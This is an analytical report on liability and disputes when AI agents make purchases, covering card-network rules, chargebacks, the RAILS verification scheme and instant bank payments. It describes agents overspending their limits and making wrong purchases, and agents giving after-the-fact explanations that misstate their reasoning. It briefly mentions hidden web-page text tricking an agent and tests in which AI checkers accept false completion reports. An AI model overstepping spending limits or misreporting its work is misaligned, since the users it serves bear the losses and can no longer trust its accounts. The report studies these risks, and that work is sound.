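Zero liability is the networks' promise that a cardholder pays nothing for unauthorised use of a card. Visa (2024) listed it among the core rules for banks that issue cards, so the cardholder claims the money from the issuer. The promise adds most to American law for debit cards, because under the law alone a customer who reports a theft late can lose hundreds of dollars. It usually depends on the cardholder taking reasonable care and reporting the problem promptly, and it does not cover some business and prepaid cards.

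Zero liability settles only whether the cardholder pays. A separate set of rules decides which company does. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $500 of shoes online:

1. The cardholder reports the charge, and the issuer credits the $500.
2. The issuer disputes the payment as fraud.
3. The network takes $500 from the shop's acquirer and gives it to the issuer.
4. The acquirer takes $500 from the shop, which has already sent the shoes.

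The shop normally bears the loss because it accepted a card number without proof of who was using it. If the shop had used 3-D Secure and the issuer had authenticated the buyer, the issuer would generally have to bear the loss, because its own check let the thief through. This network rule, called the liability shift, moves fraud losses from one party to another depending on which security measure was used.

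That gives the issuer a reason to be cautious about agents. If it earns $10 in fees on a $500 purchase, one $500 loss cancels the fees from 50 such purchases. An issuer that can't tell a shopper's agent from a thief's bot may sensibly decline both.

The shift applies only to fraud. A shop that sends the wrong shoes is still responsible for them, even if the issuer authenticated the buyer. The shift therefore doesn't settle who pays when a shopper's own agent spends $162 when the limit is $150, or picks road shoes instead of trail shoes.

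In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who runs the agent payments business at the payment processor Worldpay, writes that the card networks have not created a special liability shift for agents. Suresh thinks the existing rules handle fraud reasonably well. If an agent authenticates properly and uses a correctly issued token, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk and the cardholder keeps the right to a chargeback. Suresh considers the rules "murkier" for problems that don't amount to fraud, such as an agent misunderstanding its instructions.

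### What Visa now requires of agent providers

Visa released its rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Accounts by Goodwin, FBT Gibbons and TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* together give these main requirements:

- The agent provider registers with Visa.
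- Identity checks follow the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce.
- The agent pays with the token issued for that purpose.
- The cardholder defines the payment instructions, and the provider authenticates them.
- The provider enforces controls that match what the cardholder delegated.
- The cardholder acknowledges responsibility for what the agent does.
- The provider preserves records of the transaction, and order confirmations stay on file for 120 days.

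These requirements would help most with the broken limit. On its developer site, Visa describes two comparisons. The first checks the agent's request for a payment credential against the instructions the user authenticated. The second checks the shop's request for payment against that credential request. If the agent asked for a credential worth $162, the first comparison should fail. If it asked for $149 and the shop tried to charge $162, the second should fail.

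Visa therefore receives more information about the instruction than an ordinary card payment contains. It accepts an encrypted instruction of up to 512,000 bytes, enough for far more than a price and a shop's name. But the comparisons are reliable only if the provider sends an accurate instruction. If the shopper typed "under $150" and the provider's software recorded $250, a $162 payment would pass both comparisons.

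The 120-day period roughly matches the time Visa usually allows for disputing a payment. However, for goods or services due later, the dispute period can start on the expected delivery date. If an agent books a hotel in January for an August stay, and the provider counts 120 days from the booking, the confirmation could be gone before the guest discovers any problem. A confirmation also shows only what the agent ordered. As TinyFish points out, it doesn't preserve the reasoning that led from the user's request to that order.

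### Responsible "as if" the cardholder had paid

TinyFish, a technology company that publishes a magazine about web agents, reports that Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This is the most contentious provision. If the shopper had personally paid the $162, zero liability wouldn't apply, because nobody else would have used the card.

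Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a blog post that advises merchants on disputes, appears to say the opposite. According to the post, Visa has publicly confirmed that zero liability applies to payments initiated by AI agents, so the cardholder doesn't owe an "unauthorized" charge.

The two accounts are compatible in cases of theft. A criminal who steals a token is not the shopper's agent, so treating the real agent's payments as the shopper's own would not make the shopper responsible for the criminal's payments. The accounts are also compatible when the agent follows the shopper's instructions, because the shopper authorised the purchase and zero liability was never meant to cover it.

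They conflict when the agent exceeds the spending limit, and who pays then depends on how broadly the "as if" clause is read. On a narrow reading, it covers only what the cardholder told the agent to do. A shopper could not disown a $140 purchase just because software made it, but a $162 purchase would still count as unauthorised. On a broad reading, the clause covers everything the agent does with its token, and the shopper owes the $162.

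Visa's other requirements give some support to the narrow reading, because carefully defining and authenticating instructions would matter less if the cardholder were responsible for whatever the agent did. But Visa might want those steps simply to prevent mistakes, whoever pays for them. The broad reading fits the wording better, since it refers to the agent's actions without limiting them to permitted ones. That reading also resembles the American legal rule on people who overspend with a borrowed card. The question is unresolved, so zero liability may not cover an agent's overspending.

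Cardholders don't sign the rulebook that Visa writes for its member institutions, so the clause also needs some other way to apply to them. This may be why the rules call for an acknowledgement from the cardholder. An issuer could also write a similar term into its card agreement, or choose to refund the $162 to keep a good customer. Neither the clause nor the acknowledgement can remove a shopper's statutory rights.

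Extending zero liability to every purchase that breaks a shopper's limit would protect shoppers, but someone else would have to bear the loss. If the issuer had authenticated the payment, it would probably be liable, although it might never have seen the limit. Otherwise, the loss could pass to the merchant, even though it received a working card and sent the right product. Shoppers could also abuse the protection. Suresh warns merchants about false claims that "my agent went rogue", which a merchant can't challenge without evidence of the original instruction.

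### Mastercard's answer

As of spring 2026, Mastercard governed agents through its Agent Pay programme instead of its public operating rules. Suresh explains that Agent Pay's acceptance framework lets merchants use their existing card agreements to take payments from agents, and that some payment processors have built the framework into their systems.

In September, Mastercard gave Sataua a general assurance that "the protections you value in a card purchase today would be the same" when an agent makes the purchase through its products. This is clear for theft, because the shopper keeps zero liability and the usual rules divide the loss between the issuer and the shop.

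The same protections also leave it unclear who pays when an agent exceeds its spending limit. Cardholders are already protected against unauthorised payments, but it is disputed whether the agent's $162 payment counts as one. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record could prove that the limit was $150, but there still needs to be a rule for who pays once that is proven.

The networks' later announcements have mostly concerned risk and identity. In *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, Adams (2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing the risk from agents, alongside their shared know-your-agent work. Better identification should reduce theft by impostors, but it won't help a shopper whose properly identified agent bought the wrong item.

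### American Express's promise

American Express went further in April 2026. It announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which is meant to protect card members from charges caused by an agent's error. CardRates and PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* report several conditions:

- The customer is eligible.
- The agent is registered.
- The customer authorised the agent to complete the purchase.
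- The agent sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent.
- The charge resulted from an error by the agent.

The announcement described a future benefit, which the company "plans" to extend to its customers.

The conditions exclude many purchases. A shopper who runs a free model at home probably has no registered agent. An agent that fills in a shop's web forms, as most did in late November, might not send American Express any record of the shopper's intent. A shopper who changes their mind about shoes the agent chose correctly has no agent error to report.

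The promise could be very useful when an agent exceeds a spending limit. If the purchase intent gives a maximum of $150 and the charge is $162, American Express can see the mistake in its own records. It doesn't have to rely on the shopper's account of the limit, which removes the easiest kind of false claim. It could also prevent the overcharge by declining the payment.

In the road-shoe example, whether the record shows the agent's mistake depends on what the intent contains. If it contains the shopper's words, "trail-running shoes", the mistake is plain. If it contains a list of products that the agent drafted and the shopper approved, with the road shoe on it, the purchase matches the record. American Express would then have to decide whether an error includes a mistake the agent made before the shopper approved anything. It would face a similar question if hidden text on a web page tricked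 the agent, because it could treat the purchase as an agent's error, a criminal's fraud or both.

American Express is better placed than Visa or Mastercard to offer this kind of promise. It issues many of its own cards and often deals directly with shops, so it can decide by itself to absorb a loss. Visa and Mastercard would have to impose the cost on thousands of banks or on the shops behind them. But Suresh notes that the promise covers only the card member and doesn't settle what the shop absorbs. After refunding the shopper $162, American Express could absorb the loss or try to recover the money from the shop.

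### Three losses under three networks

The table shows who is likely to pay when an ordinary consumer card is used, leaving aside any statutory rights. "Authenticated" means the payment met the network's conditions for shifting fraud losses to the issuer.

| Network | Theft | Broken limit | Poor choice within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Cardholder pays nothing; the issuer usually pays if the payment was authenticated, otherwise the shop | Unresolved; the cardholder pays if the "as if" clause covers excess spending | Cardholder, unless the shop accepts a return or a dispute over the goods succeeds |
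| Mastercard | Same as Visa | Unresolved; the company promises existing protections but hasn't said who pays | Same as Visa |
| American Express | Cardholder pays nothing; the issuer or the shop pays, depending on authentication | American Express plans to protect the card member if the purchase meets its conditions; the shop's share is unclear | Depends on whether the choice counts as an agent error |

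People in the industry also regard these questions as open. Before Visa released its rules, Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the rules "are not fully formed yet". In May 2026, a month after the release, the U.S. Payments Forum, a trade group of banks, networks, merchants and processors, published a summary of its March conference. Digital Transactions (2026) reported that one of the group's big concerns was still how to establish responsibility when an agent's payment goes wrong. *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026), from Visa's consulting arm, lists liability allocation among the parts of the payment system that still need to evolve.

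TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* reports that Visa and Mastercard's public guides had no separate dispute category for agents when TinyFish examined them, after Visa's July announcement of live agent purchases at four European merchants. It also reports that a cardholder who denies making an online purchase still goes through the same Visa dispute category as before the April rules.

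A new liability shift would need a reliable way to mark the payments it covers. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes distinct identifiers for transactions that agents initiate, which would let banks apply different risk rules to them. EMVCo has set up a task force on agent payments, and its September draft raised the possibility of a shared indicator. Suresh hopes this work will lead to new liability rules that don't overburden any one party. EMVCo can supply the technical means, such as a data field showing that the shopper signed a mandate, but the networks would still have to decide who pays when that field is empty or the purchase contradicts the mandate.

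### The agent provider's place in the network

In the earlier example, the provider's software recorded the shopper's limit of "under $150" as $250. The shopper knows what they typed, the shop knows what it delivered, and the issuer knows it approved $162. Only the provider is likely to hold both the original message and the wrong limit. It is also the only company that can correct the software.

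Yet TinyFish reports that, under Visa's public rulebook, the agent provider plays no part in authorisation (the issuer's approval), clearing or settlement. The provider supplies the token and information about the instruction, and the banks and the network do the rest. Visa's Jack Forestell told the Associated Press that disputes still depend on whether the shopper meant to buy and whether the shop handled the sale properly. He added that agents create uncertainty between the two. The provider does its work between the shopper's decision and the shop's handling of the sale.

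Visa calls the provider a token requestor, a company with an identification number that lets it request tokens. Visa also allows an "agent enabler" to hold the number and request tokens for several providers. A small provider may therefore deal with the enabler instead of Visa, which puts one more company between the network and whoever made the mistake.

A chargeback sends money back along the route it took, from the shop's acquirer to the shopper's issuer. The provider is outside settlement and never received the $162, so reversing the payment takes nothing from it. To make the provider pay, Visa would need a separate rule and a way to collect.

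The theft case has the same weakness. If a criminal steals card numbers from the provider and uses one at a shop that doesn't authenticate buyers, the shop can lose $500 because of poor security at a company it has never dealt with. Restricted tokens reduce this risk, but some users type their card number into an agent's chat window.

Visa can put some pressure on registered providers. Goodwin expects companies that follow the networks' rules will probably avoid network fines and assessments, which implies that companies that break them may not. A fine could persuade a provider to keep better records. But the money wouldn't go to the shopper or the shop, and a provider that followed every rule could still have an agent that made expensive mistakes.

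Card networks have written rules to cover other intermediaries before. Visa's 2024 rulebook had a section on acquirers' responsibilities and liabilities in their agreements with marketplaces, digital wallet operators and payment facilitators (companies that sign up small shops to take cards). The acquirer is responsible to the network for the intermediary, then recovers its losses through its contract with the intermediary.

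Visa could do something similar for agents by requiring every provider to have a sponsoring bank. If a provider's error cost a shopper $162, the network would collect from the sponsor, and the sponsor would collect from the provider. The sponsor would have a reason to examine the provider's software before anyone lost money, but also to turn away small developers, because one faulty update could produce thousands of claims against a company with little money. Someone would still have to decide whether the provider had made an error or the shopper had changed their mind.

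There may be good reasons to keep agent providers out of settlement. A company that only passes on instructions may not need the licence that is often required to hold or move customers' money. Keeping providers out also prevents a faulty or hacked agent from diverting funds in transit. Visa could assign losses to providers without letting them handle payments, but its current rules treat them as "transactional intermediaries", a term used by lawyers quoted in Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026). The same lawyers point out that most regulation still assumes a direct sale between a merchant and a consumer.

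### Can contracts pass the loss to the provider?

The networks don't have to do this themselves, because companies can agree by contract to share losses. A large retailer could let an agent provider connect to its checkout only if the provider promises to cover losses from disputes the agent causes. If a shopper then won a dispute over the $162 payment, the network would take the money from the retailer as usual, and the retailer would bill the provider. FBT Gibbons makes the general point that network rules set the baseline, but contracts can change who bears the loss.

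It advises banks to settle in advance how the issuer, acquirer, AI platform and merchant will divide the loss from a disputed agent purchase, and which logs each must keep. It also recommends that contracts with AI companies include audit rights, information about the model and a promise to cover losses. Banks need these terms partly because AI companies that aren't banks generally don't have to test and validate their models to the standard banking regulators expect.

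Contracts work best between large companies. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk of authorisation disputes to the agent platform, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so. A retailer with 10,000 disputes of $162 each has $1.62 million at stake and can afford lawyers to negotiate and enforce the agreement. A shop with two such disputes a year will probably accept the platform's standard terms. If the platform brings in many customers, those terms might make the shop cover the platform's losses.

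A contract also requires the parties to have dealt with each other. When an agent uses a store's commerce protocol, the store can require it to accept terms about losses before it buys anything. If the agent fills in the store's web forms instead, the store can't do this, and it may not learn that an agent was involved until it receives the dispute.

A provider that covers only part of the losses its agents cause may have too little reason to improve its software. Suppose its agents make a million purchases a year, and one in every thousand breaks a limit, at an average cost of $100. The losses total $100,000, and a $60,000 improvement to the software would prevent 80% of them. That would save the provider $80,000 if it paid for all the losses, but only $40,000, less than the improvement costs, if its contracts made it pay for half. It might still make the improvement to protect its reputation,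 but the shops, banks and shoppers paying the other half could not force it to.

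## How would a dispute over an agent's purchase be decided?

Before companies can divide a loss, someone has to decide whether the customer's complaint is valid. For card payments, this usually happens through a chargeback. Goodwin's example of the badly timed flight would be hard to decide this way, because the agent obeyed every instruction and the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered.

Suppose a traveller with an American credit card asks an agent for a flight from Paris to Denver on 12 August, with at most one stop, for less than $500. In May, the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $480. It allows one hour in Chicago, where the traveller must clear customs, collect their bags and check them in again. The traveller notices the short connection in July, and the airline refuses a refund.

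### From complaint to arbitration

If the card is a Visa, the dispute goes through these stages:

1. The traveller complains to the issuer. Most people start there: according to Visa's *Dispute Resolution*, 76% of customers with a dispute go straight to the issuer without giving the merchant a chance to fix the problem.
2. The issuer picks a reason code, which is the network's label for the type of complaint. The code determines the deadline and the evidence that matters.
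3. The issuer gives the traveller a provisional credit of $480, which it can take back later, and recovers the money from the airline through the network.
4. The airline accepts the loss or sends evidence against the claim through its acquirer.
5. If the issuer rejects that evidence, the two banks try once more to settle. This stage is called pre-arbitration.
6. If they still disagree, either bank can ask Visa to arbitrate. Visa reads the file and decides which bank pays.

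Visa's guidelines give cardholders 120 days to dispute a payment as fraud and merchants 30 days to respond, according to the *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants fight disputes. Merchants often have less time because their payment processor needs some of it. Chargeflow, another dispute company, reports that the processor Adyen allows merchants nine days to respond for payments processed locally in the United States and Canada, and 18 days elsewhere.

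Some complaints about travel and other services delivered later can arrive up to 540 days after the payment, but fraud claims don't get this extension.

According to Chargeflow, a bank has ten days to request arbitration after pre-arbitration fails, and Visa has charged $600 for a ruling since April 2025. If the loser pays that fee, the airline would need a better than 56% chance of winning to justify arbitrating over a $480 ticket, even ignoring staff time. The network will therefore probably rule on few disputes about ordinary agent purchases.

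Mastercard adds an informal step before the formal chargeback, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, a guide to dispute software for banks. Mastercard asks the merchant to offer a refund or voucher, or to send evidence that the cardholder made the purchase. If the merchant doesn't respond, the formal chargeback follows.

### Which complaint fits the flight?

The traveller could try several categories from Visa's *Merchant disputes* page and Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023).

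| Category | The traveller's argument | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | "I never approved this flight" | The traveller gave the agent the card and the task |
| Not as described | "This ticket can't get me to Denver" | The airline listed the correct times |
| Misrepresentation | "Someone sold me an unusable connection as a usable one" | If anyone misled the traveller it was the agent, and the agent provider isn't the merchant |
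| Services not provided | "I couldn't board the second flight" | The flight left with a seat for the traveller |
| Cancelled services | "I cancelled and got nothing back" | The ticket was non-refundable |

These categories all concern the conduct of a thief or a seller. For each one, Visa (2024) lists what the merchant may have done, or failed to do, to cause the dispute. Neither network has a category for purchases in which the seller was competent but the buyer was careless, because until recently the buyer was the customer rather than an agent acting for the customer.

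The claim for cancelled services may be the traveller's best chance. The airline would have to rely on its no-refund terms, which it may have shown only to the agent. Goodwin advises merchants to show users their terms before the agent completes a purchase. A traveller who never saw the terms could argue that the airline hadn't properly disclosed them, although the airline would reply that showing them to the traveller's chosen agent was enough.

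The airline could also defend the one-hour connection. Airlines don't normally sell a connection on a single ticket if it is shorter than the airport's official minimum, so an hour may be possible, even if unwise. The problem would have been easier to fix in May. US rules generally require airlines to offer a free 24-hour hold or cancellation period on bookings made at least a week before departure. An agent provider could give the traveller a chance to use that period by immediately sending the full itinerary with the customs stop marked.

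The issuer also has to classify the complaint. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* points out that banks must fit such complaints into existing legal and network categories without clear guidance, and advises them to work out an approach before the first large batch arrives. Visa has known about the difficulty for some time. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, Visa executive Rubail Birwadker imagined asking for a blue bag and getting a black one, then asked, "How does compelling evidence work in that case?" Compelling evidence is Visa's term for material a merchant submits to rebut a dispute.

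### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could show | Can a dispute file carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's words | Agent provider, and the traveller if they kept the chat | Whether they mentioned connection times | As an attachment |
| The mandate | Agent provider, and sometimes a wallet, merchant or network | The route, date, price limit and number of stops | As an attachment; it has no field of its own |
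| The agent's log | Agent provider | Which flights the agent compared, and whether it registered the customs stop | As an attachment, in no standard format |
| The order record | Airline | The flight times and fare terms at checkout | Yes |
| The issuer's approval | Issuer and network | That the card and the amount passed the issuer's checks | Yes |

Merchants usually answer a fraud claim with the issuer's approval, data about the buyer's device and location, address and card-code checks, any 3-D Secure result and proof of delivery, according to Evidora. None of this would show whether the traveller wanted an hour in Chicago. Merchants can also submit other documents with an explanatory letter, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, so an airline could attach a mandate if it had one. But the most useful records belong to the agent provider, which is not a party to the dispute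 between the airline and the issuer. The airline has nine days to respond and may not find out in that time which provider to ask.

Neither large network appears to have changed its dispute forms for agents. TinyFish found in August 2026 that the networks' public guides had no dispute category for agents, no field for the contents of a mandate, no evidence category for how an agent interpreted its instructions, and no standard for submitting a record of its decisions. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, which lists the main network changes for merchants, includes 14 from the two networks. Most concern fees, and none adds a dispute code for agents, though the list could leave out a minor change.

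The Transaction Link Identifier, which is on PayPal's list, could still help. Mastercard is introducing this reference number, which must stay with a payment throughout its life, and companies should comply by 1 December 2026. An investigator could use it to connect the approval, the final charge and the dispute. If the agent provider stored the same number with its log, anyone with access to both the log and the payment records could match them, but the number itself contains no information about the traveller's request.

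### RAILS: checking the purchase before the money settles

A chargeback begins after something has gone wrong. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose making the decision earlier, while the payment can still be stopped. They work at Evolutionairy AI, which is developing the system. They argue that chargebacks address failures by the seller, and so miss cases in which an agent orders the wrong thing from an honest seller.

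Under RAILS, the parties first sign a description of the task, including what would count as success. After the agent acts, it and outside systems submit evidence. A panel of checkers, which can include ordinary code, AI models and people, compares the evidence with the description. RAILS then sends the payment system an instruction to release, hold or return the money. The instruction is provisional until the appeal period ends.

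Each piece of evidence belongs to one of six classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example from the flight |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's unverified statement | "Booked a suitable flight" |
| SIGN | A statement signed by the agent | A signed log of its search |
| WIT | A statement signed by a third-party witness | A mandate issued through the card network |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result | A flight schedule from an independent data service |
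| ATT | A record from protected hardware that vouches for the software it ran | A search log produced on such hardware |
| PROOF | A mathematical proof that a computation was correct | Proof that a program compared the times correctly |

The classes run from weakest to strongest, except that WIT and REC aren't ranked against each other. A witness (WIT) confirms that it observed something, whereas a receipt (REC) shows that an outside system processed it. The agent's signature ranks low because it stops the agent from later denying that it made a statement but doesn't make the statement true.

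The parties also choose a floor, φ, which is the weakest class of evidence they will accept for a given decision. If S is an instruction to move money and B is the evidence behind it, the soundness condition is:

**RAILS issues S only if class(B) ≥ φ**

To enforce this, RAILS ranks each checker by the weakest item it relied on and ignores any checker below the floor. For example, if the floor is REC, RAILS ignores an AI model that bases its verdict even partly on the agent's own statement.

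Under this rule, a checker that relies on both a witness statement and an outside receipt ranks only as SIGN, the strongest class that lies below both. It could then lose its vote, even though two independent sources that agree would strengthen a case in most disputes, so RAILS needs separate checkers for the two kinds of evidence.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan illustrate the process with a user who wants a 100-watt laptop charger for no more than $60. The agent buys a 65-watt version for $45 from an approved shop. The Mastercard mandate is valid, and the shop ships what the agent ordered. One AI checker accepts the agent's statement that the charger matches the request, but RAILS disregards that check. Another checker finds the 65-watt rating in an independent product specification and fails the purchase. RAILS assigns the fault to the agent and asks the network to hold the payment. If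 the payment has already settled, RAILS can provide only a finding of fault and an estimate of the loss.

The charger purchase fails the check because the signed task included "100 watts". If the traveller's task had included "at least two hours in Chicago", a simple comparison with the schedule would have flagged the flight too. Without that condition, RAILS would pass the booking. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a task that misstates the user's wishes, so RAILS shares this limit with signed mandates. A travel company could reduce the problem by adding a minimum connection time to its standard template.

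### What the RAILS tests found

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan built a working version and tested it only on artificial cases. The main test used 180 invented reports in which agents said they had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug. Nine AI models judged the reports, first alone and then as checkers inside RAILS. When defective work was supported only by evidence below the floor, the models alone accepted between 0% and 96.7% of it, while RAILS, with the floor in place, accepted none.

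RAILS achieved that zero by not relying on such evidence at all, which also blocks honest work. In a separate simulation, no transactions went through when the floor was fixed at ATT, compared with 40.7% when it varied with the amount at stake. In another group of cases, an unsigned note was the only sign of a defect, and RAILS neither approved the work nor declared it faulty. A company that pays on completion may be able to accept an undecided result, but a traveller needs to know whether they have a seat.

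RAILS also never broke the soundness condition in about 1.23 million simulated transactions under attack. The paper describes these as "conformance results rather than discoveries", since the software did what its rules required. The formal proof is short because the condition is built into those rules. It assumes that someone classifies the evidence correctly, that checkers honestly report what they used, and that the signed task contains the floor the parties intended. It does not guarantee that the parties chose a sensible floor. In the simulations, catching a dishonest checker took a median of about 547 rounds of audits when auditors sampled 2% of cases, and 46 when they sampled 40%.

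The tests support the claim that the floor works as designed. They don't show how often RAILS would catch a real agent's bad purchase, or how many good ones it would delay. The charger purchase is a worked example on paper, and a card network would have to agree to act on RAILS's instructions before anyone could try it with real payments.

### How far to trust an agent's log

Some people in the industry expect agents to make disputes easier to settle, and Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* suggests that agents may help merchants defend themselves. This is plausible because a human shopper leaves little record of their thinking, while an agent's software can keep the request, the options it found and the one it chose. The dispute would be nearly over if the log showed that the traveller had read "one hour in Chicago, customs required" and pressed "approve". A log might instead show that the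 agent had rejected a three-hour connection to save $10, which would make the agent's mistake just as clear.

The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911 advises companies to collect such evidence by recording an agent's permissions when the user grants them and logging what the agent does throughout the purchase. Chargebacks911 sells a system that keeps these records. Suresh, who works for a processor on the merchants' side, warns that without a signed mandate a disagreement between shopper and agent "becomes a coin flip", and that issuers tend to favour the cardholder.

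But the agent provider writes the log and may owe money if the log reveals a mistake, so it could choose to leave out the three-hour connection. If the provider sent the network a hash of the log at the time of purchase, anyone could detect later changes, but not entries that were false or missing from the start.

The model's explanation of its choice deserves even less weight. If someone asks in July why it picked the Chicago flight in May, the model generates new text, which may have little to do with the process that selected the flight. It might describe the connection as "efficient" because that sounds like a reason. RAILS puts such statements in its lowest class.

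One RAILS test gives limited support for this ranking. It used 30 pairs of identically worded reports, with one report in each pair about sound work and the other about defective work. No model accepted the honest reports more often than the false ones, and no reader could have done better, because nothing in the text distinguished them. The test shows why a dispute needs evidence from outside the report, but it can't measure how often agents' explanations are wrong.

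A sensible dispute process would therefore weigh entries in the same log differently. The airline can check which flights and fares it offered in May, so those entries could carry considerable weight. An entry that counts against the provider, such as the rejected three-hour connection, is also fairly credible. The model's explanation might help an engineer find the fault, but it shouldn't be used to decide who gets the $480.

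Even an accurate log can't settle a dispute over a vague request. TinyFish contrasts "find me something good" with an instruction to buy a particular item from a particular seller for less than $200 by Friday. Even with a perfect record of the first request, the parties would still argue about what "good" meant.

### Disputes as a record of what goes wrong

Each dispute leaves a dated record of the merchant, amount, type of complaint and outcome. Together, these records could show that an agent keeps making the same mistake. The volume of disputes is large. Mastercard's *What’s the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025, updated June 2026) forecasts 359 million chargebacks worldwide in 2029, 37% more than in 2025.

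For agents, though, the record is hard to interpret. Suppose agents book 1,000 travellers on trips with unworkable connections. Of these travellers, 600 pay the airline to change their flight, 300 travel anyway and 100 dispute the charge. If issuers code 50 of those disputes as fraud, 30 as services not as described and 20 as cancelled services, spread over 40 airlines, each airline sees two or three unremarkable complaints. Without a code for agents, nobody at the network would have an obvious reason to connect them.

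The other 900 travellers file no dispute. They may stay silent because the loss is small, because they blame themselves for a careless instruction, or because they never learn that the agent passed over a better option. Mistakes that cost the user no money, such as an agent sharing a home address, don't lead to disputes either.

Efforts to prevent disputes could make the record of agents' mistakes even less complete. Visa's Order Insight service gives issuers more details about an order when a customer first asks about a charge, which can resolve the problem before it becomes a dispute. This helps the customer, but the agent's mistake then doesn't appear in the chargeback figures unless the issuer logs the enquiry.

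The record also contains complaints that aren't evidence of any mistake. According to CardPaymentOptions' *How to Fight Chargebacks*, a guide for merchants, well over half of all disputes are "friendly fraud", in which customers typically contest legitimate purchases. A rise in disputes about one agent could mean that its software had got worse, or that its users had learned to blame it when contesting legitimate purchases.

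Other records would fill some of the gaps. Suresh suggests tracking each agent's return rate alongside its chargeback rate, which would account for people who return the wrong shoes without contacting their bank. RAILS would keep a history of every task it checked, whether or not the user complained, although the paper warns that an old failure could count against an agent long after someone had fixed it. An agent provider could also ask a random sample of users whether they got what they wanted. That would reach people who never complain, but the provider would again be collecting evidence about itself.

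## What changes when an agent sends an instant bank payment?

A card dispute works because the network can take money from the merchant's acquirer weeks after the sale. Instant bank payments have no general equivalent. Suppose an agent finds the running shoes for $120 at a fake shop and pays by instant transfer at 3 a.m. The fraudster receives the money within seconds and can send it on to another bank before the shopper wakes up.

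### Why the money doesn't come back

A payment is final once neither the payer nor the payer's bank can cancel it. On FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant rail, this takes five steps and a few seconds:

1. The payer's bank checks the payer's identity and balance, then sends a payment message.
2. FedNow checks the message and asks the recipient's bank whether it will accept the payment.
3. The recipient's bank accepts or refuses.
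4. If it accepts, FedNow moves the money between the two banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve.
5. The recipient's bank lets its customer use the money.

The last step is safe for the recipient's bank only because the payment is final. If the payer's bank could take back the $120 two weeks later, the recipient might already have withdrawn it, and the recipient's bank would have to cover the loss. Banks would protect themselves by holding incoming payments for days, so the payments would no longer be instant. Card networks have less trouble with reversals because an acquirer has a contract with each merchant and can usually deduct the disputed amount from the merchant's later sales, whereas a bank transfer can go to anyone with an account.

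Finality applies between banks and doesn't determine what a bank owes its own customer. If a thief sends $500 from an American consumer's account, Regulation E can require the bank to refund most of it, even if the bank can't recover the money. But when an agent exceeds its instructions, the customer may have no legal right to a refund, and instant payments have no chargebacks. Useful controls therefore have to work before the bank sends the money.

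### RTP and FedNow

The United States has two main instant payment networks. The Clearing House, which large banks own, opened RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve opened FedNow in 2023. Both carry only push payments, so a shop can't pull money from a customer's account. It can send a request for payment, which appears in the customer's banking app much like a bill, but the money moves only if the customer approves. An agent that can operate the app could approve a fake request as easily as a real one, and the bank would see an ordinary approval.

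The payment networks' own limits are far too high to protect a consumer. The Clearing House raised RTP's maximum to $10 million per payment in February 2025, and FedNow adopted the same maximum that November. These limits suit companies that pay large invoices or buy property.

Each bank can set lower limits for its customers. FedNow also lets a bank set thresholds for the value and number of payments a group of customers can send in a given period. A bank could use these to cap an agent's possible losses, but only if it could tell the agent's payments from the customer's own. Otherwise the agent gets whatever limit the customer needs for other purposes. For example, a bank that lets a customer send $5,000 a day so that they can pay rent would also let their agent send $5,000 to fake shops.

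After a mistake, the payer's bank can send a request for return of funds, a message asking the recipient's bank to send the money back as a new payment. The recipient's bank can refuse, and it may want its customer's permission before taking money from the account. An honest shop that received $240 for two pairs when the shopper wanted one might well agree, but a fraudster won't and has probably emptied the account by then.

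### UPI Circle: giving the agent its own limit

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is the fullest test of agents on an instant payment system, because its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), has tried to build controls for agents into a system that much of the country uses. PIB's *UPI* (2026), a summary from the Indian government's press office, reports that UPI connected 741 banks in July 2026 and processed 23.7 billion payments worth ₹29.87 trillion, or about ₹1,260 ($13) per payment.

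UPI payments usually need the account holder's PIN. NPCI has two products that let someone else pay without that PIN, within limits. It launched the first, UPI Circle, in August 2024. UPI Circle lets an account holder share access with up to five trusted people, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). Under "partial delegation", the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. Under "full delegation", the other person can complete payments alone, up to ₹5,000 (about $53) each and ₹15,000 (about $160) a month.

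On 8 October 2025, NPCI opened UPI Circle to software and connected devices. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- NPCI must approve each type of device or software, although it had not published a list by late November 2025.
- The account holder links the software through two-factor authentication, and can link at most five devices or programs.
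- The limits of ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month apply to each one separately.
- In the first 24 hours after linking, the total limit is ₹5,000.
- The software can pay only merchants in India, so it can't send money to individuals or abroad.
- Before each payment, the account holder's bank must check the identity of both the device and the user.

These rules limit the agent rather than the customer, which solves a problem that RTP and FedNow leave to individual banks. Someone can keep a high limit for rent while their agent is limited to ₹15,000 a month. But five linked programs could together spend ₹75,000 a month, or about $790.

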